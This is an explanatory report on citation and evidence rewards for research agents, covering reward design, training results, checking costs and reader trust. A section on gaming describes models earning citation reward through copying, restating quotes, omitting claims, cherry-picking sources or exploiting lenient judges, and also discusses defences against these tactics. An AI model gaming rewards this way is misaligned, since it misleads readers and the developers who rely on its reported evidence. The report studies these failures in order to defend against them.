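A statement counts only if the agent's response names everyone and everything in it, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. Suppose an agent names the author, the town and the engineer, but the pages it cites support only the first and third statements. The third counts because it contains the answer, but the first doesn't because no supported statement connects the author to the town. The agent satisfies one statement out of three.

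The total reward is

R = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × O × E

where O is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. E is the agent's share of satisfied statements divided by the highest share among its answers to the same question. If another answer satisfied all three, the one in the example gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80. A wrong answer gets 0, however good its citations. A lucky guess with no evidence gets 0.70.

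The next table compares versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent. The figures are the average percentage of correct final answers across four benchmarks, under two different limits on how much text the agent could work through.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Plus a reward for correct answers | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Plus a reward for correct answers and evidence | 38.2% | 43.0% |

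With the larger limit, rewarding only correct answers did not improve on supervised training, while the evidence reward added about 5 points. This fits the paper's explanation that agents rewarded only for the answer learn shortcuts, such as guessing after checking one or two of the conditions.

These scores count correct answers, so they don't measure citation quality. The reward also tests citation placement only loosely, because its judge reads all the cited pages together. A page attached to the wrong sentence can still support a statement, even though that citation would be nearly useless to readers.

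### Training DR Tulu without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues turned off DR Tulu's citation reward after 650 training steps, because it had levelled off and slowed training. To test the effect, they continued training from that point to step 1,300 both with and without the citation reward. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. They conclude that the rubric produced most of the improvement.

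That is a fair conclusion about the overall quality of the reports, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about citations. Only one of the four benchmark scores in the average, the one for a set of scientific questions called SQAv2, includes citation quality. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, and so an eighth of the average. If both had dropped by 8 points, the average would have fallen by only 1 point, which small gains elsewhere could have offset.

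The SQAv2 score barely changed, at 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without, so a large drop in citation quality is unlikely. But the published comparison doesn't give the citation scores separately, and both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. The experiment shows that a model can keep most of what it learned for another 650 steps without the reward, but not whether it would have learned to cite well if it had never had the reward.

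The main training run gives some reason to keep the reward. Shao and colleagues turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The table combines their SQAv2 results with those Zhu and colleagues list for two intermediate versions.

| Version | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
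| Step 1,900 | Off since step 650 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Step 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first 1,000 steps, and the citation reward was on for most of them. Precision and recall then each fell by about two points while the reward was off. Precision later recovered, but recall did not. SQAv2 has only 100 questions, so changes of two points could be noise. The early gain is far too large to be noise, but the rubric and the citation reward were both active then, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

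### How models could game these rewards

The table lists five ways a model can earn a citation reward without giving readers better evidence. Researchers have observed some of these, and the rest are predictions based on how the rewards work.

| Behaviour | Why it would raise the reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or quoting so much that support is trivial | A copied sentence always agrees with its source. | Inferred. Shao and colleagues name copying as a hack but don't measure it. |
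| Restating the quote instead of answering | The restatement is easier to support than an answer. | Observed in individual answers, but not traced to the reward. |
| Avoiding claims that need evidence | A claim that isn't there can't fail. | Inferred for citation rewards, observed with other factuality rewards. |
| Choosing agreeable sources | The judge sees only the passages the model chose. | Inferred. |
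| Exploiting a lenient judge | Weak evidence passes. | Observed with rubric rewards, inferred for citation rewards. |

When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that do, which only restated the quote it gave from a page as evidence. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

A subtler example appears in a long DR Tulu answer about a variant of CACNA1A, a gene linked to a rare form of migraine. Its conclusion that the variant probably causes migraine by making nerve cells too excitable has no citation. The next sentence has one, but only for the claim that a medical database lists the variant as harmful. Someone skimming the answer might assume that this citation also supports the conclusion.

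The citation reward would only partly discourage this. If the judge gave the conclusion 0 and three easily supported sentences around it 1 each, the average would still be 0.75. The example doesn't show that training caused the pattern, since the model may have learned it from the answers it imitated earlier.

Choosing sources that agree with the answer is harder to detect. Like the raters, GopherCite's reward model received the answer and its quote without the rest of the document. It could therefore have assigned the top score to the claim that the Eldry footbridge is safe for crowds, supported by a quote of the 2016 finding that a later inspection overturned. Menick and colleagues warned about such selective quotes but didn't measure whether training made them more common.

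*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the best evidence on lenient judges. On its medical and scientific rubrics, a weak judge's scores rose much more than those of a panel of stronger judges. Similarly, a version of DR Tulu that skipped supervised training earned the highest reward during training but did much worse on the benchmarks. Its developers suspect that this version may have learned to produce what the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored highly, though the benchmarks also used different rubrics.

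But a weak judge doesn't always ruin training. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps using Qwen3-8B, the small model from which they had built the agent, as both judge and rubric writer. The average benchmark score rose from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT-4.1 models. Other models did most of the benchmark judging, so the gain didn't come only from learning what Qwen3-8B scores highly. This may have worked because the rubrics included facts from searches, and it is fairly easy to check whether a report mentions a given fact.

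### How well the defences work

**Quote length limits.** GopherCite's training subtracted points for empty or very short quotes, and its raters could prefer answers with less to read. DeepRubric gives less credit when cited claims are shorter than four words or 18 characters. These rules guard against the simplest ways to game the reward, but neither paper compares training with and without them.

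A limit on quote length would make it harder to overwhelm a reader with text, but it could also remove evidence that a claim needs. In the test on medical guidelines, the rate of full support rose when the model was prompted for complete evidence instead of a short passage. A better rule might ignore length and give no credit for any sentence that the judge could delete without losing support. ALCE already treats unnecessary citations in a similar way.

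A length limit also doesn't prevent restatement, since the strawberry answer and its quote were both short. A separate check of whether the answer was a plausible reply exposed the problem. DR Tulu handles such problems by having a model read groups of answers during training and add rubric points that penalise recurring faults. In a small experiment with one question, this made the trained model less likely to answer with irrelevant computer code. Shao and colleagues say the same approach can suppress copying, but give no figures.

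**Penalties for uncited claims.** In both DR Tulu and DeepRubric, a fact that needs a citation but lacks one scores 0. The model can avoid the 0 by finding a source or by deleting the fact. In the ten-claim example, deleting the uncited fact raises the average from 0.833 to 0.926. The penalty therefore has to be combined with a measure of completeness, such as the rubric, and works only for facts that the rubric mentions.

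The judge must also identify which claims need a source. DeepRubric's prompt exempts summaries of claims that already have citations. A model could use this exemption to add a new conclusion without a source, such as "Overall, the footbridge is safe for crowds" after several cited sentences about its repairs. To prevent this, the judge would have to check whether the cited claims together establish the summary.

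GPT-4.1-mini judged DR Tulu's citations during training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them on SQAv2. Citation precision still rose by 25 points and recall by 20, which is good evidence that the improvement wasn't specific to one judge. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge can miss the same gaming as the first.

A stricter judge during training would be harder to game, but in Leung and colleagues' benchmark, the judges that accepted the fewest unsupported citations also rejected nearly half of the good ones. A model trained with such a judge would often lose reward for citing correctly, and might learn to avoid this by copying its sources.

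CaRR gives no reward for a wrong answer, so an agent gains nothing by finding sources that support it. This is a stronger defence where the right answer is known, but it can't be used for open-ended reports, which have no single correct answer to compare with.

Menick and colleagues had several people rate each of GopherCite's final answers. The raters for short questions came from the group that had supplied the training data, so the reward model might have learned that group's habits. The researchers recruited new raters for explanations, and the model still improved from 36.4% to 66.9%.

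The raters were told to use only the answer, the quote and the document's title. With these, they could spot an answer that merely repeated its quote, but not a quote that left out an important condition. People who check for gaming therefore need the source as well, though they will still miss some errors, as the specialists in the DeepFact study did.

A random check can also be too small to catch answers that game the reward. If 2% of answers do, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If 0.5% do, the chance is only 39%. Gaming raises the reward, so it should be more common among the highest-scoring answers, and reviewers could take part of their sample from those.

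Developers can also test a reward before training starts. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible false ones. The judge scored the original higher 93.9% of the time with DeepRubric's rubrics, and 86.8% of the time with rubrics based on the question and passages retrieved with it. Developers could test a citation reward in a similar way by removing a date or condition from each quote and measuring how often the score falls.

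## What checking costs in computing and in readers' time

A reward for supported claims requires a verdict on every claim in every answer the model writes during training, so small differences in the cost of a verdict add up. For one answer with M claims, the cost of checking is roughly

C = s + M(q·e + v + j)

where s is the cost of splitting the answer, q is the number of searches per claim, e is the cost of one search, v is the cost of the verbatim check and j is the cost of one verdict from the support judge. If the answer already comes with quotes, q is zero.

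Suppose an answer has 30 claims, each with a quote. Splitting the answer uses 1,900 tokens, with 1,300 to read the instructions and the answer and 600 to write the list of claims. Each verdict uses 450 tokens, with 300 for the instructions, 100 for the claim and its quote, and 50 for the reply. The 30 verdicts therefore use 13,500 tokens, or 88% of the total.

The verbatim check uses no tokens. An ordinary computer can look for 30 quotes in a 100-page report in well under a second. The check can also save money, because a quote that fails doesn't need a verdict. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rates in the test on medical guidelines, about 22 of the 30 claims would have a quote but only 17 would have an exact one, which would save five verdicts.

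The amount of evidence the judge reads has a much larger effect on the total number of tokens. Including 2,000 tokens of surrounding text with each quote, to guard against misleading quotes, would raise the total from 15,400 to 75,400.

### Systems that search for evidence

Wan and colleagues counted the model calls and searches that each of the older systems needs. The table applies their formulas to an answer with 20 sentences and 30 claims, assuming three searches per claim for SAFE and one for VeriScore. It also assumes that FaStfact splits the whole answer in one call and searches for only half of the claims.

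| System | Model calls | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50 | 0 |
| VeriScore | 50 | 30 |
| SAFE | 200 | 90 |
| FaStfact | 16 | 15 |

SAFE makes 20 calls to split the sentences and six for each claim: one to rewrite it, one to check its relevance, three to write search queries and one for the verdict. FActScore needs no web searches because it looks for evidence in a stored copy of Wikipedia.

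In Wan and colleagues' own tests, which ran every system on the same model, SAFE used an average of 49,622 tokens per answer, VeriScore 22,848 and FaStfact 5,615. FacTool used only 4,480, but its scores were the furthest from those of human annotators. FaStfact saves tokens by splitting long stretches of text into claims at once, which did not seem to make its claim lists worse. Its claim count was closest to the annotators' when it read at least 28 sentences at a time.

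Even the most expensive of these systems costs far less than human checking. In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE with GPT-3.5 cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with the $4 that Min and colleagues had reported for human annotators. Both figures are old, and model prices have changed a lot since.

### The cost of a training run

The training run in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used 3,920 questions and four answers to each, or 15,680 answers. At 30 claims per answer, a checker that searched once per claim would have to run 470,400 searches and judge 470,400 claims. Splitting each answer into claims with one call would account for 3% of the model calls. Human checkers would cost about $63,000 at $4 per answer.

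Time was a bigger obstacle than money. The original VeriScore took two minutes per answer, so checking the answers one after another would have taken 22 days. The researchers rewrote it to process all of an answer's sentences at once, then all its claims at once, and to run the searches in parallel. This reduced the average to under five seconds per answer, or at most 22 hours for the whole run.

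The faster version still gives a verdict on every claim. The researchers ran it on 32 Nvidia H100 processors and used another 40 to train the model and generate its answers, so checking took up 44% of the processors.

### What splitting adds to a single call

Splitting uses far fewer tokens if the judge lists the claims and decides on them in one call. Zhang recorded how many tokens the judges used in the comparison of splitting with a whole-answer rubric. The table shows the average per call for Claude Opus 4.6, counting both the text it read and the text it wrote.

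| Dataset | Whole-answer rubric | Split the answer | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 365 | 336 | 327 | 431 |
| ASQA | 493 | 570 | 631 | 852 |
| QAMPARI | 511 | 803 | 862 | 1,258 |

Splitting the answer used 8% fewer tokens than the rubric on TruthfulQA, where answers are short, but 57% more on QAMPARI, where the judge had to write out long lists. Splitting the reference used 28% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA and matched the labels far more often. On QAMPARI, it used 69% more tokens with almost no gain in agreement with the labels.

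### Cheaper judges

Using a cheaper model as the judge reduces the largest term in the formula. Leung and colleagues estimated the cost per decision of their eight judges from published prices in June 2026. The table lists these costs as multiples of the lowest, along with each judge's F1 score for deciding whether the cited page was relevant to the claim.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 on relevance |
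|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 |

More expensive models were not reliably better judges. GPT-5-mini judged relevance best, at about 1/23 of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. On factual support, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came close to Opus's F1 at about 1/27 of the cost, but it accepted about three times as many unsupported claims.

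A developer could combine the two by having Flash Lite check every claim and Opus recheck only the rejected ones. For an answer with 27 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, Flash Lite would reject about eight, and the combination would cost 30% as much as using Opus for everything. Opus would restore many of the supported claims that Flash Lite had rejected. But it wouldn't recheck the unsupported claims that Flash Lite had accepted, so this arrangement suits people who mainly want fewer false alarms.

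### Judging claims in batches

A judge can also decide on many claims in one call, so it reads the instructions only once. In the 30-claim example, this would reduce the tokens used for verdicts from 13,500 to 4,800. The saving is much larger if every verdict requires the same long document. With a 10,000-token source, 30 separate calls would use 313,500 tokens and one joint call 14,800. If each claim needs a different 2,000-token passage, a joint call saves only 12%.

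Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested batching on legal work in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*. They come from LangChain, which sells tools for testing AI agents, and Harvey, a legal AI company. An agent completed 40 tasks, and judges decided whether its work met 2,348 criteria, about 59 per task. The criteria were requirements for a good legal document, so judging them is similar to judging quotes but not the same.

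Judging criteria in batches made the same model about ten times cheaper, but its verdicts matched the reference, Claude Opus 4.7 judging one criterion at a time, less often. When DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, judged criteria separately, it passed 10.7% of those that Opus had failed, and this rose to 15.6% when it judged them together. If those were its rates of accepting false claims, and its errors were independent, its chance of catching every false claim in an answer with three of them would fall from 71% to 60%.

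Of the criteria that Opus had failed, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48.4% when it judged them separately and 34.7% when it judged them in batches, so a cheap model can be a very lenient judge. Trivedy and colleagues made DeepSeek slightly stricter by telling it to break each criterion into a checklist, which reduced its false passes to 9.5% and 14.2%. All these rates are calculated as if Opus were correct, though GPT-5.5 disagreed with it on 4.3% of the criteria.

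### Skipping claims the model is sure of

FaStfact and EAVer skip the search for claims that a model can judge with high confidence from its training. If half the claims in an answer qualify, the number of searches and separate verdicts halves.

A checker that skips searches when it is confident risks leaving its confident mistakes uncorrected. If it skipped the search for 15 of 30 claims and was as accurate on them as EAVer was when highly confident (about 85%), it would get about two of them wrong. Mistakes may also cluster, because a model that learned a popular misconception will tend to assign it high confidence.

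Skipping claims also removes the main benefit of requiring quotes, because the reader gets no evidence for those claims. Skipping makes more sense when comparing models, where only the average matters, than when checking an answer that a doctor will act on.

### Whether quotes save readers time

The reader still has to compare each claim with its quote. If each comparison takes 20 seconds, checking 30 claims takes ten minutes. In the earlier worked example, the judge rejected about four claims. Looking up only those, at a minute each, would take about four minutes, but the reader would miss any false claims that the judge had accepted.

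Experiments suggest that readers check answers faster when they are pointed to the evidence. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes SymGen, in which a model writes pointers to cells in a table and software fills in the values. Sixty people recruited online checked summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. In some summaries, the researchers had replaced one number with a different number from the table, at most two higher or lower.

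Each person checked two plain summaries and two in which hovering over a number showed the cell it came from. With these pointers, people took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50 and felt 5% more confident in their decisions, but they were no better at spotting errors. A wrong number's pointer led to the wrong cell, so readers could have noticed the mismatch, but evidently many didn't.

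*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in a question to the places where the model uses them in its reasoning. Over 240 trials, people took about 47 seconds to judge an answer with highlights and 62 seconds without. However, the highlights also made people more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and highlights raise the share of right answers that readers accept from 80% to 85% but lower the share of wrong ones they reject from 70% to 55%. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 82%, even though readers now miss almost half of the wrong answers instead of under a third. (These percentages are invented.)

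### Source passages compared with explanations

The kind of help matters as well as its speed. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The facts ranged from where a study took place to its main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a study in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

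The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of help:

- the full article;
- the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer;
- an explanation by a language model of why the answer was appropriate.

People given the three paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. People given the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more of the wrong answers. This problem seemed worse with complex answers, for which the full article may be the safest choice.

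The explanations may have been unusually persuasive because the model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It still identified some answers as incorrect in its explanations. The result is a good reason to show readers the source's own words before any commentary.

These paragraphs are the closest equivalent to exact quotes in any of the reader experiments, but a search program chose them by matching words, whereas a chatbot that quotes its sources chooses its own evidence. The wrong answers also contradicted the article outright. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice a true quote that misleads by leaving something out.

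### Trust without checking

Citations seem to encourage readers to save time by not checking answers at all. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. They reported less trust when they checked the citations, perhaps because checking exposed bad sources or because they checked answers they already doubted.

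*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in 90-minute sessions with 21 people, most of them researchers or industry experts. Participants put questions from their own fields to Google and to You.com's chatbot, Bing Copilot or Perplexity, and described their thoughts aloud. One said of citations, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

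All 21 participants found citations that didn't support the statements they were attached to, and 14 complained that verifying the answers was extra work. One objected that the products listed sources without showing which part of each they had used. Copilot users could see a source by hovering over a sentence, and they reported that this made it clearer where the information came from. An exact quote beside each claim would help more, because readers wouldn't have to find the right passage. The sessions help explain why people don't check, but 21 volunteers can't show how common this is among ordinary users.

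In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it provided sources. When the answer was right and came without an explanation, sources also raised the average time people took to 1.24 minutes. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed conflicts between wrong answers and their sources. This could explain why Ding's result differed, since people can trust an answer more after only glancing at a random citation, but have to read a relevant one to spot an error in the answer.

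Specialists also prefer answers they can trace. In *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with the researchers' own chatbot, UroBot, on ten cancer cases. UroBot searches for relevant documents and shows a preview of the source text with each reference.

| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
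|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources properly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

ChatGPT's citations were often hard to use. About 28% were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% didn't identify a section. But the study can't show that source previews made the urologists more accurate, because UroBot also found its information differently and gave better recommendations. A fairer test would show doctors the same answers with and without quotes, and measure how many errors they catch and how long they take.

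### Limits on quoting

A checker can quote only what it can read. Wan and colleagues note that FaStfact's searches work less well when the relevant information is behind a paywall. Software can't run a verbatim check on a page it can't open. If the software has access but the reader doesn't, the reader can confirm that the quote supports the claim but can't read the text around it.

Copyright also limits how much can be quoted. In 2026, users published what they say are hidden instructions from commercial chatbots. One set, for ChatGPT, allows at most 25 quoted words from most sources. Another, for Claude, allows only one quote per source, which must be shorter than 15 words. These extracts didn't come from the companies' own documentation, and the rules may have changed.

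If the limits are accurate, they would make it hard for those products to quote evidence for every claim. In the medical test, Claude Opus 5 quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of claim, so a 35-word claim would come with about 42 words of quotation. The footbridge answer takes all five of its quotes from one report, so a limit of one quote per source would remove four of them. A developer could avoid limits on what the model writes by having software copy the passages, but copyright law would still apply to what the software displays.
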